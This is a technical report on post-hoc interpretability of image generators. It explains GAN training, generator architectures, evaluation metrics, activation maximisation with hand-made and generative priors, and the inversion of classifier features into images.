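# Explaining trained image generators: activation maximisation, network inversion and causal-unit editing in GANs

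## How a GAN generator turns random numbers into an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other until one, the generator, produces images resembling those in a training collection. The generator takes a list of random numbers and computes an image from it. The other network, the discriminator, takes an image and outputs an estimate of the probability that it came from the training collection. People who train a GAN on photographs of kitchens supply only the photographs, without marking the ovens or windows, and the training procedure does not assign a task to any component inside the generator. The trained generator still produces kitchens with ovens and windows in sensible places, so something inside it must control where they go. The techniques in this report are used after training to find out what that is.

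### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a game between two players, which they compared to counterfeiters and police. Write $G(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's output on an image $x$. Both players act on a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

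The first term is an average over training images and rises as $D$ gives them higher probabilities, while the second is an average over generated images and rises as $D$ gives them lower ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise $V$ and the generator's weights to lower it, and Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one update of each. Because both networks are differentiable, the generator's updates can use more information than a pass or a fail. The gradient of $D$ with respect to the image gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the discriminator's output, and backpropagation uses this to compute how to change the generator's weights.

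For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{data}(x) / (p_{data}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{data}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of training images and generated images. If the densities match, this equals 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guess. The 2014 paper proves that the game converges to this point, but assumes that training can change the generator's distribution directly. Real training changes the weights of deep networks, and Goodfellow acknowledged in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the convergence result does not apply to this case because it depends on convexity.

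$V$ depends only on finished images. Two generators with the same outputs would get the same score even if their interiors were entirely different, so any order inside a generator is a by-product of training. The discriminator is usually not available to help explain the generator either, because practitioners normally discard it when training ends.

### One latent code on its way through a progressive GAN

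Much of the early work on explaining generators used the progressive GAN from *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017). Training started with 4×4-pixel images and repeatedly added layers that doubled the resolution, so the networks learned large-scale structure before fine detail. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the dimensions of the version most relevant here, which generates 256×256 images.

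The generator's input is a latent code $z$, a vector of 512 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. The generator passes it through 15 convolutional layers. Each layer is one step of the calculation and outputs a stack of small two-dimensional grids called feature maps. The channel that produces a feature map is called a unit, and each number in the map is the unit's activation at that position.

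| Layers | Grid | Units per layer | Image area under one grid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 pixels |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 pixels |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 pixels |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 pixels |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 pixels |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 pixels |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1 pixel |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1 pixel |

The first layer turns the 512 numbers of the latent code into 512 feature maps of 4×4 cells, where each cell is a weighted sum of all 512 numbers. Later layers compute locally. For example, a unit in layer 4 has 64 positions, and at each one it takes a weighted sum of the activations in a 3×3 neighbourhood across all 512 feature maps of layer 3, using the same 4,608 weights every time. A nonlinearity then multiplies negative values by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and a normalisation step rescales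 the 512 activations at each position to a fixed overall size. To move to the next resolution, the network copies each cell into a 2×2 block. The fifteenth layer mixes the 32 feature maps of layer 14 into the three colour channels of the image.

The table gives some idea of what a unit could represent at each depth. A layer-4 unit has one number for each area of 32×32 pixels, though later convolutions spread that number's influence somewhat further. One number can set how strongly foliage should appear there, but it can't specify the outline of a leaf. A layer-14 unit has one number per pixel and only one more layer after it, so it can affect little except local colour and texture.

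To study a particular layer, it helps to cut the generator in two there. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, write

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r), \qquad G(z) = f(h(z))$$

where $h$ is everything up to and including the chosen layer, $r$ is that layer's output, and $f$ is everything after it. At layer 4, $r$ consists of 8×8×512 = 32,768 numbers. The later layers of a progressive GAN see nothing else, so if a tree appears in the image, $r$ certainly contains the information that produced it. Bau and colleagues therefore did not ask whether information about trees is in $r$. They asked how $r$ encodes it, and in particular whether a small set of units accounts for the trees at a given place while the remaining units hardly matter to them. Training does not guarantee that such a set exists. The information could just as well be spread thinly over all 512 units.

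*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, the other generator that comes up repeatedly below. Its convolutional layers start from a learned constant, a 4×4×512 block that is the same for every image, rather than from the latent code. The code goes to a separate eight-layer mapping network, which turns it into a second vector of 512 numbers, $w$. From $w$, each layer computes a scale and an offset for every one of its feature maps, so the code affects the image by turning feature maps up and down at every depth. Random noise, added after each convolution, supplies incidental detail such as the placement of individual hairs. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) simplified this in StyleGAN2 to a single scale per input feature map, which multiplies the convolution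 weights. In the notation above, the later layers $f$ of a StyleGAN therefore take $w$ and the noise as inputs as well as $r$. Changing the scales later became a popular way to edit images.

### Active before the object exists

Researchers had been interpreting the units of image classifiers for years before they turned to generators, and the vocabulary they carried over can mislead. A classifier takes an image as input, so a unit that responds wherever the image contains a lamp shade can reasonably be called a lamp-shade detector. Bau and colleagues found that the activity of unit 381 in the kitchen generator also coincides with lamp shades, but this unit cannot be detecting them, because the image does not exist yet when the unit becomes active. Its activation is an early step in a computation that may produce a lamp shade in the image.

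Finding that a unit and an object go together, in however many images, does not establish that the unit produces the object, because every unit in a layer depends on the same latent code. Suppose that some codes lead to outdoor scenes, where one group of units draws the trees and another unit brightens the sky. The sky unit will tend to be active in pictures with trees even if it contributes nothing to the trees.

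An intervention can separate the two cases. The experimenter keeps $z$ fixed, computes $r$, overwrites the activations of the chosen units and runs $f$ on the altered features. If the trees vanish when the units are turned off, drawing them depended on those units. The original and altered images share every random number and every weight, so they differ only because of the experimenter's change. Neuroscientists and economists rarely get an experiment this clean. A null result is harder to interpret, since other units may be able to draw the same object. With a generator, the effect is visible in the image, whereas the same experiment on a classifier changes a label or a score.

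### Three questions for a finished network

The techniques in this report are "post-hoc", which in the survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) means that they interpret a model after training, whereas intrinsic techniques train the model to be easier to study. The position paper *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) adds that post-hoc methods don't depend on how the model was built and trained, apart from simple conditions such as differentiability. The techniques for generators fit that description loosely, because most need access to the weights and activations, and some exploit the design of one particular architecture. They also examine the model's internals, which post-hoc work need not do. The tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for example, uses "understanding" to mean explaining a model's behaviour as a black box, without explaining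 its internal representations.

Each of the techniques in this report starts from a different question:

- Which input makes this unit respond most strongly? Activation maximisation searches for that input.
- Which internal features, or which latent code, lie behind this image? Inversion works backwards from the picture to recover them.
- What changes in the picture if these units, or these weights, change? Interventions and edits answer this by running the altered generator.

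*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a standing objection to all post-hoc work in terms of language models. Ordinary training optimises prediction and does not create variables that are both understandable and coupled to the model's output. A post-hoc method may find such variables, but they are not guaranteed to exist. The objection largely applies to GANs too, since $V$ scores only the finished image. Each generator must therefore be tested to see whether it has usable units.

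GANs play two easily confused roles in this literature. In one, the generator is a tool for studying another network. For example, a researcher who wants to know what activates a unit in a classifier can search over a generator's latent codes instead of raw pixels, which keeps the candidate images looking natural. The resulting images are evidence about the classifier. The generator limits what they can look like, but its own units remain unexplained. In the other role, the generator's own units are the object of study. Early work on activation maximisation and feature inversion mostly concerns classifiers, while the interventions described later concern generators.

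### Segmentation, FID and perceptual distance

A person can look at one edited picture and see that the tree is gone. To judge ten thousand pictures, researchers rely on automatic measures, and the main ones are neural networks that make errors of their own.

A segmentation network labels each pixel of an image with an object class. The GAN studies used one from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which combined several annotated datasets into a collection of 57,095 images with 335 object classes, along with labels for parts, materials and textures. Applied to a generated image, the network yields a mask for "tree", and the number of pixels in the mask measures how much tree there is. Such masks are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Two regions of 100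 pixels that overlap in 50 have an IoU of 50/150, or about 0.33. The version that Bau and colleagues used was rough by this measure, with an average IoU of 54.2% for materials, 28.8% for parts of objects and 23.4% for whole objects. Scores differ widely among the hundreds of classes, and common things such as trees and buildings may well score above the average. The method cannot detect objects outside its list of classes. If an intervention distorts a tree so badly that the network no longer labels it, the tree counts as removed.

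The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, pass both sets through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record the activations of its last pooling layer. They treat each set of activations as a Gaussian cloud, with mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated images and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones, and compute

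$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better. The illustrations of generated faces range from an FID of 500 down to 3. On a later set of high-resolution faces, the StyleGAN paper reports an FID of 8.04 for the progressive GAN and 4.40 for StyleGAN. Longer training and better tuning had already lowered the progressive GAN's FID to 5.25.

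FID can show whether an intervention has made a generator's images less realistic overall, but it cannot measure the quality of a single image. In the StyleGAN2 paper, Karras and colleagues also show pairs of generators with identical FID and plainly different image quality. They suspect this happens because FID uses the Inception-v3 classifier, and networks trained the way it was rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely on shape. An edit that bends a building out of shape but keeps its brickwork could therefore raise FID only slightly.

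The simplest way to compare two images is by the difference between their pixels, but this is a poor measure because blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal and its pixel values only a little. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) instead compare the activations that the two images produce in a pretrained network. At each position in several layers, they rescale the vector of channel activations to unit length, weight the channels, and take the squared difference between the two images. They then average over positions and sum over layers. The result is called LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), and inversion methods use it to measure how closely a reconstruction resembles its target.

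Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by collecting 484,000 human judgements, most of them choices about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Guessing would score 50%. People were 73.9% consistent with one another, pixel distance scored 63.2%, and the features of three standard classifiers scored between 67.0% and 68.9% without being fitted to the human data. The features therefore closed a third to a half of the gap between pixel distance and people. The study used patches of only 64×64 pixels to focus on low-level similarity, so a small LPIPS distance is better evidence that two images match in local appearance than that they contain the same objects.

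## From 2009: synthesising the image that most excites a neuron

Neuroscientists looked for images that excite living cells long before researchers used activation maximisation to do the same for artificial neurons. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. They had to try one image after another. In an artificial network, backpropagation computes how each pixel affects a unit, so a researcher can directly construct an image that excites it.

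### Gradient ascent on the pixels

The simplest approach is still to run many photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, objected that the researcher must then decide how many images to keep and guess what they have in common, and that only part of each image may matter to the unit. They proposed searching all possible images instead. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of the chosen unit on an image $x$, with the network's weights fixed. The search is for

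$$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

The constraint fixes the length of the vector of pixel values, because otherwise the search could often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixel values, computed the gradient of $a$ with respect to each pixel and took a small step along that gradient. They then rescaled the image to the average length of the training images, and repeated these steps until the activation stopped rising. The calculation resembles training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights.

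For a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, $a(x) = w \cdot x$, the answer can be worked out by hand. Most later work replaced the fixed length with a penalty on squared length, which gives the objective

$$J(x) = w \cdot x - \lambda \lVert x \rVert^2, \qquad \nabla J(x) = w - 2\lambda x$$

The gradient is zero at $x = w/(2\lambda)$, so the image that most excites the unit is its weights displayed as a picture, bright where a weight is positive and dark where it is negative. Changing $\lambda$ changes only the contrast. With two pixels, weights of 3 and −1, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the image is $x = (3, -1)$. $J$ has a single peak, so gradient ascent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting image. The fixed-length version gives $\rho w / \lVert w \rVert$, which is the same picture at a different contrast.

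Activation maximisation is hardly necessary for a linear unit, because one can look at its weights. A third-layer unit has no direct weights on pixels, and its activation may have many peaks, so searches from different starting images could end in different patterns. Erhan and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural scenes. From nine random starting images, most searches for a given unit ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They found this surprising and suggested that either they had been consistently lucky or these units had one dominant peak. When they fed each pattern to the other units, it mostly excited only the unit it was made for.

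Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the penalised version to a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and maximised the raw score for a class, such as one breed of dog. They chose the raw score over the probability that the classifier computes from all the scores, because a search can raise that probability by lowering the scores of other classes. However, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) note in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, that an image made by maximising the raw score of the "hartebeest" unit is likely to excite the "impala" unit strongly too, so it may not show what distinguishes the two antelopes. They recommend maximising the logarithm of the probability, which worked well in their experiments.

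### Unnatural images and hand-made penalties

An unconstrained search on a large classifier usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. The unit responds strongly and the classifier may label the image a bell pepper with high confidence, but a person sees no pepper in it. Training shapes a unit's responses to photographs, which are a tiny fraction of all possible images. On other images, its activation can be high for no reason a person would recognise.

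Small changes to many pixels can also add up to a large change in activation. Suppose a linear unit takes as input a colour image of 224×224 pixels, stored as 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and its weights have an average size of 0.05. Raising each number by 0.01 where its weight is positive, and lowering it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, increases the activation by about 75, though the image looks almost the same. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that the gradient of a deep network often has large components at high spatial frequencies, whereas natural images consist mostly of low ones. A search that follows the gradient therefore fills the image with fine speckle.

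The usual remedy was to maximise $a(x) - R(x)$, where $R$ penalises some way of looking unnatural, or to interfere with the image between steps. Nguyen and colleagues list many such devices in their survey:

| Device | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| Penalty on the size of pixel values | Extreme colours |
| Penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) | Speckle |
| Blurring the image or its gradient at each step | High frequencies |
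| Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step | Patterns that work only at one exact alignment |
| Starting from an average of real photographs, or favouring changes near the centre | Fragments scattered over the image |

The images became much easier to recognise, but mostly in their local texture. An image for the bell-pepper unit might still contain several pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. Either the classifier had learned to recognise only the skin, or the search had failed to produce a whole pepper that the classifier would have responded to more strongly.

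Each penalty is also an assumption about what images are like, made before looking at the unit. Maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the peak of a probability density proportional to $e^{a(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}$, so the penalty acts as a prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that the resulting image always mixes what the unit responds to with what the penalty favours. A penalty on total variation, for instance, can make the image too smooth. They also warn that the peak of a density can be unlike the samples drawn from it. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest at the origin, yet nearly all its samples lie about 32 units from there.

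Zhu and Cangelosi instead stored the image as a set of waves (its Fourier transform) and let the search adjust the waves. Every image remains possible, but changing one wave changes pixels all over the image, so the search takes a different route and tends to end at a smoother image. They applied this method to three convolutional classifiers and to ViT-B/16, a transformer in which information can pass directly between distant parts of the image. The "ladybug" unit yielded red-and-black spots in all four. The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries, which Zhu and Cangelosi attributed to its global processing. But they judged the images by eye, and according to the 2019 survey, different architectures often need different search settings, so some of the diffuseness may come from the search.

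### Searching a generator's codes

In 2016 the best images came from leaving pixels behind and searching the inputs of a generator. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, named the method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximisation. It works as follows:

1. Take CaffeNet, a classifier trained on about 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, and cut it off after its sixth layer, fc6. What remains turns an image into a code of 4,096 numbers.
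2. Obtain a generator $G$ that turns such codes back into images. Its training penalised differences from the original photograph in pixels and in features, and also used a discriminator, as in a GAN.
3. Choose a unit $h$ in the network under study, and write $\Phi_h$ for its activation. Keep the weights of both networks fixed.
4. Starting from some code $y$, compute the image $G(y)$ and the activation $\Phi_h(G(y))$. Backpropagate through both networks to find how each of the 4,096 numbers affects the activation, and change $y$ to increase $\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert$, with $\lambda = 0.005$.
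5. Clip each number to the range from 0 to $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation over the codes of real photographs. Repeat steps 4 and 5, then display $G(y)$.

This generator takes the features of a photograph as input, rather than the random noise used by the generators in the previous section. Nobody specified a distribution of codes during its training, so the clipping is a crude way to keep the search among codes that real images produce.

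Nguyen and colleagues tried generators trained on codes from several layers. Codes from convolutional layers gave images full of repeated fragments, while codes from fc6 gave whole objects. They suggest that each number in a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search has to coordinate hundreds of areas with nothing that represents the whole object. The images of lipsticks, table lamps and birds looked more realistic than those of any earlier method. They compared each image with the closest training photographs and found no sign of copying.

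The generator was trained on ImageNet, where most photographs centre on one object, but it also produced convincing scenes for a CaffeNet-like classifier of 205 kinds of places. Its images were worse for two networks with different architectures, GoogLeNet and especially a 50-layer ResNet, although both classify ImageNet more accurately than CaffeNet. A poor image may therefore mean only that the generator and the network are badly matched, so it is risky to compare networks by their images.

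They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was, so the quantity the search maximises does not indicate which images a person will find informative. They chose the penalty weight, the number of steps and the learning rate by random search, keeping the settings that gave the best-looking images, so human taste affected the results before anyone interpreted them.

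The method was most useful when it suggested something that could be checked on real data. A video made to excite one unit of an activity classifier had frames in no sensible order. Shuffling the frames of real videos then made little difference to the classifier's decisions. The 2019 survey describes another case, in which images made to elicit the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch" contained branches but no birds. When the researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph, the captioning network still mentioned one.

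DGN-AM's main weakness was that its images for a given unit were nearly all alike. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept producing a close-up of a single plant against green. These images resembled the nine training photographs that excited the unit most, while ordinary photographs of cardoons vary far more. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this by treating the search as a way of drawing samples. Writing $h$ now for the code and $C_c$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, each step is

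$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \left(R(h_t) - h_t\right) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log C_c(G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term replaces the length penalty with a learned prior. In this term, $R$ is a network that restores damaged codes, so $R(h_t) - h_t$ points towards codes typical of real images. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves the code towards the class, and the last term adds random noise. A small separate network for $R$ barely improved on DGN-AM. The images became far more varied when $G$ and the encoder together served as $R$, with $G$ generating an image from the code and the image then passing back through the classifier to give a new code.

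Earlier researchers had labelled unit 196 in the fifth layer of the classifier AlexNet as a face detector. The new method produced more varied images for this unit, including human faces and dog faces but also objects that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house.

### How much of the picture comes from the generator

A generator that produces almost only natural-looking images will return one almost regardless of what the unit responds to. If the image for the lipstick unit shows a whole lipstick, the unit may depend on all of it, or on just a patch of red, with the generator adding the tube.

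Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the DGN-AM paper by training classifiers on 2,000 classes each: 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and distorted versions of the same classes. For one classifier, the distortion cut photographs into quarters and reassembled them at random. For another it swapped the colour channels, and for a third it blurred the photographs. The same generator then produced whole objects in natural colours for the ordinary classes, and cut-up, miscoloured or blurry ones for the distorted classes. So the generator can produce unnatural images when the unit responds to them. This is good evidence about broad properties such as layout and colour, but it doesn't settle whether a particular detail, such as the lipstick's tube, comes from the unit.

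They also investigated why some units did not produce a complete object. The images for "school bus" usually did not show a whole bus, and only about 2% of the training photographs in that class showed one in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. The researchers moved the standard-view photographs into a separate class and retrained the network. The unit for the new class produced whole buses, with wheels and windows, which suggests that the earlier images had reflected the training data. Even so, three of the same researchers accept in the 2019 survey that a powerful prior increases the risk of misleading images.

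Another check is to make a second image without a generator. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (Szabó, Katona and colleagues, 2020) did this for channels of a classifier of facial attributes, making one image by searching pixels and another by searching StyleGAN2's intermediate vector $w$. The two kinds of image often shared unusual facial features, which is reassuring because the pixel search had no face generator that could have added them. Other details, such as the person's gender, recurred across runs of the StyleGAN2 search, but they could still be artefacts because every run started from the same average $w$.

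A more demanding check is to repeat the search with a second generator that tends to produce different kinds of images. Wang and Ponce (2026) did this with living neurons in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*. Two earlier teams had used generators of this type to find images that excited neurons in macaques, and some of the results looked like monkeys or like nurses whom the animals often met. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once for each recording site. One used DeePSim, which mostly produces textures and is a feature-inverting generator of the kind in DGN-AM. The other used BigGAN, which produces photorealistic objects.

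Gradients cannot be computed through a brain, so Wang and Ponce used an evolutionary algorithm. It proposes a batch of codes, a monkey views the image generated from each code for a tenth of a second, and the algorithm uses the neural firing rates to choose the next batch. A search counted as successful if firing rose significantly above its initial level. The table gives the number of successes in 154 paired searches with two monkeys, at three successive stages of visual processing.

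| Area | DeePSim (textures) | BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the first cortical stage | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, intermediate | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT, in the inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass. Both images drove the neurons about equally strongly. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image could easily have concluded that the site responds to birds, but the curved edge of the neck was apparently enough. Across sites, the image regions most closely tied to firing matched better between two searches at the same site (median correlation 0.13) than between searches at different sites (0.004), though even the same-site match was modest. The generators also differ in architecture and training, so their tendency to produce textures or objects may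 not explain all of the contrast.

Wang and Ponce ran the same comparison on units of artificial classifiers. DeePSim's images produced higher activations than the more realistic generator's at every depth, including the output layer.

Researchers can also study the brain this way without a generator. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes a model that predicts human brain-scan responses from a classifier's activations, and uses it to synthesise images that maximise the predicted response of a single point in the scan or a whole region. This removes the generator's influence, but the images can be no more accurate than the model's predictions.

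### Diffusion models as priors

Several recent methods produce realistic images by using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) write that activation maximisation had seen little progress in recent years, partly because its images were hard to interpret. Their system searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion generate images that excite chosen units of a classifier. The prompt then serves as part of the explanation. DiffExplainer, by contrast, optimises the prompt as free vectors instead of words. In a study with 100 participants, DEXTER's images did better than DiffExplainer's on concepts and context but worse on shape, texture and colour.

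Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can only express what language can describe, while many features inside a vision model have no name. Their own method applies the activation directly to the diffusion process. Given a model $p(x)$ of natural images, they want to draw images from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

This distribution is the closest to $p$, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, among all those with the same average activation. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. At each denoising step, the method estimates the finished image, computes how to change it to raise the activation, and shifts the process slightly in that direction. Because the method draws samples instead of searching for a maximum, it avoids the problem that a maximum can look unlike any typical sample.

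They tested it on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, after adjusting the competing methods to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a common concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, a search over Fourier coefficients. These ratings measure how clear the images are, and a clear image can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that affect the model. A later section covers experiments on whether such images help people predict a unit's behaviour, and on networks that researchers altered to produce false images.

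### A generator's own units

So far the generator has been used to study another network, but researchers can also maximise the activations of its own units, which are functions of the latent code $z$. For a layer-4 unit of the progressive GAN, one can define $a(z)$ as the average of the 64 numbers in its feature map. A researcher can then sample, say, 10,000 codes and display the images with the highest $a(z)$, or search for a high value by gradient ascent on $z$.

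Here the objection about borrowed realism largely disappears, since the researcher is studying the generator's own tendencies. The prior is also known exactly. The codes come from a Gaussian whose log density is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$ plus a constant, so a penalty on squared length is no longer a guess. But the penalty pulls $z$ towards zero, while nearly all 512-number codes drawn from this Gaussian have a length close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$. Fixing the length at that value, as Erhan and colleagues did with their images, keeps the search closer to the codes used in training.

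Ranking images by a unit's activation creates a selection bias in both classifiers and generators. Suppose 50 of 10,000 generated images show a church tower and activate a unit at about 10, while 2,000 show trees and activate it at about 6. The top nine images will all show towers, although trees appear in nearly 98% of the images where the unit is clearly active. Taking every image above a threshold is not much more reliable. Zhou and colleagues show that, for rare features, most images selected this way are just above the threshold, so a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning for the unit.

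Despite this, ranking is still standard for newer generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) records the activations of features inside the diffusion model FLUX.1 while the model processes 100,000 prompts. It tracks each of the four denoising steps separately and shows the five prompts that activate a feature most.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) instead searched for exciting inputs to one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. It compared the layer's raw channels with the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. An image for raw channel 25 mixed fur, eyes, paws and feathers, while an image for autoencoder feature 9984 showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. The top-ranked images for feature 9984 shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture. That composition is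 easy to overlook in the ranked images, and the search made it clearer.

However, the searches ended in noise unless they started from an image made by artificially amplifying the same feature. The diagonal strokes drove the feature to an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use. They show what could push the feature to an extreme, which is not necessarily what the feature does when the model draws a picture.

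Neither ranking nor searching solves the problem of the sky unit from the previous section, because a unit can be highly active in pictures of things it does not draw.

### Painting with activations

*Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (Herdt and Maass, 2024) avoids the search. Because a generator outputs an image, one can put chosen activations into a hidden layer and run the remaining layers once, which is fast enough for interactive use. A classifier requires a search because the image is its input.

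They studied whole activation vectors instead of single units. An activation vector holds the values of all the units in a layer at one position. A vector of random values would probably be a combination that never occurs in the generator, so they generated an image and copied the vector $v$ from one position. They then wrote $v$ into every position of the layer. In a StyleGAN2 trained on wild animals, a vector from a patch of fur filled the image with fur. A vector from an eye produced one long, stretched eye at the top of the image and fur below it.

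Herdt and Maass call vectors of the first kind tileable. An eye apparently needs different activations around it, so for vectors like the eye vector they wrote $v$ only into small blocks on a grid and left the original activations in between, which produced a grid of eyes. Blocks of 2×2 or 3×3 positions worked best, since smaller ones sometimes had no visible effect and larger ones stretched the structure. To sort vectors automatically, they made both versions of the image for 2,048 vectors, compared them using a pretrained classifier's features, and classed a vector as tileable if the two versions were similar.

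A user can also paint with the same operation, by marking a region where the program replaces the activations with a vector from a library. Herdt and Maass did this with a GAN trained on microscope images of tissue, using vectors for different tissue types, including a skin cancer. Since the user chooses where each tissue goes, every painted image comes with a map of its contents. They proposed using these pairs of images and maps to train networks that outline tumours, but did not test whether this improves the networks.

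In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues had painted with small sets of units, and the result depended on the surroundings. They could not, for example, put a door in the sky. Herdt and Maass report that replacing the whole vector lets them paint a structure into any context. However, because this replaces all the units at once, the experiment no longer shows which ones matter.

Another limit is that the same vector can look different in different images, because StyleGAN2's later layers also depend on $w$. In the tissue GAN, painting could also combine two laboratory stains in one image, which the fully trained generator did not do on its own. Such an image shows what the later layers do with an unusual input, but may be weak evidence of how the generator normally draws tissue.

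## From 2014: recovering the features behind an image, and the objects a GAN leaves out

Activation maximisation starts from a unit and searches for an image, whereas inversion starts from a particular image. The term "inversion" has two meanings. In feature inversion, researchers try to reconstruct a photograph from the features a classifier computed from it, to see how much of the photograph those features retain. In generator inversion, they search for a latent code from which a generator reproduces a given image. When this search fails, the failure can point to things the generator is unable to draw.

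### Rebuilding a photograph from a classifier's features

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treated feature inversion as a search over pixels. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the activations of a chosen layer on an image $x$, and $\Phi_0$ for its activations on the photograph. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

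The first term measures how far the current image's features are from the photograph's. The second penalises extreme pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, like the hand-made penalties in the previous section. The procedure differs from activation maximisation mainly in that it tries to match every activation in the layer to the photograph's, rather than make a single activation as high as possible.

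A classifier can compute almost the same features for many images, so Mahendran and Vedaldi ran the search several times for the same photograph and compared the results. Any difference between the reconstructions is something the layer's features do not determine. They inverted 20 successive processing steps of a classifier closely modelled on AlexNet, using 100 photographs. Reconstructions from the first few steps recovered nearly the whole image. Those from all the convolutional layers still resembled the photograph, though they became fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the last few layers contained recognisable parts in the wrong arrangement. A photograph of a flamingo, for instance, produced several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes.

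The last layer's reconstructions looked the worst but had the smallest error. Their features differed from the target by 8.5% of the typical distance between two photographs' features, compared with 10% to 26% for the other layers. This can happen because the error compares only features, and a jumble of parts can easily match the last layer's 1,000 numbers. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened the penalty $R$, the last layer's error fell to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural. So the penalty was partly responsible for making the reconstructions recognisable.

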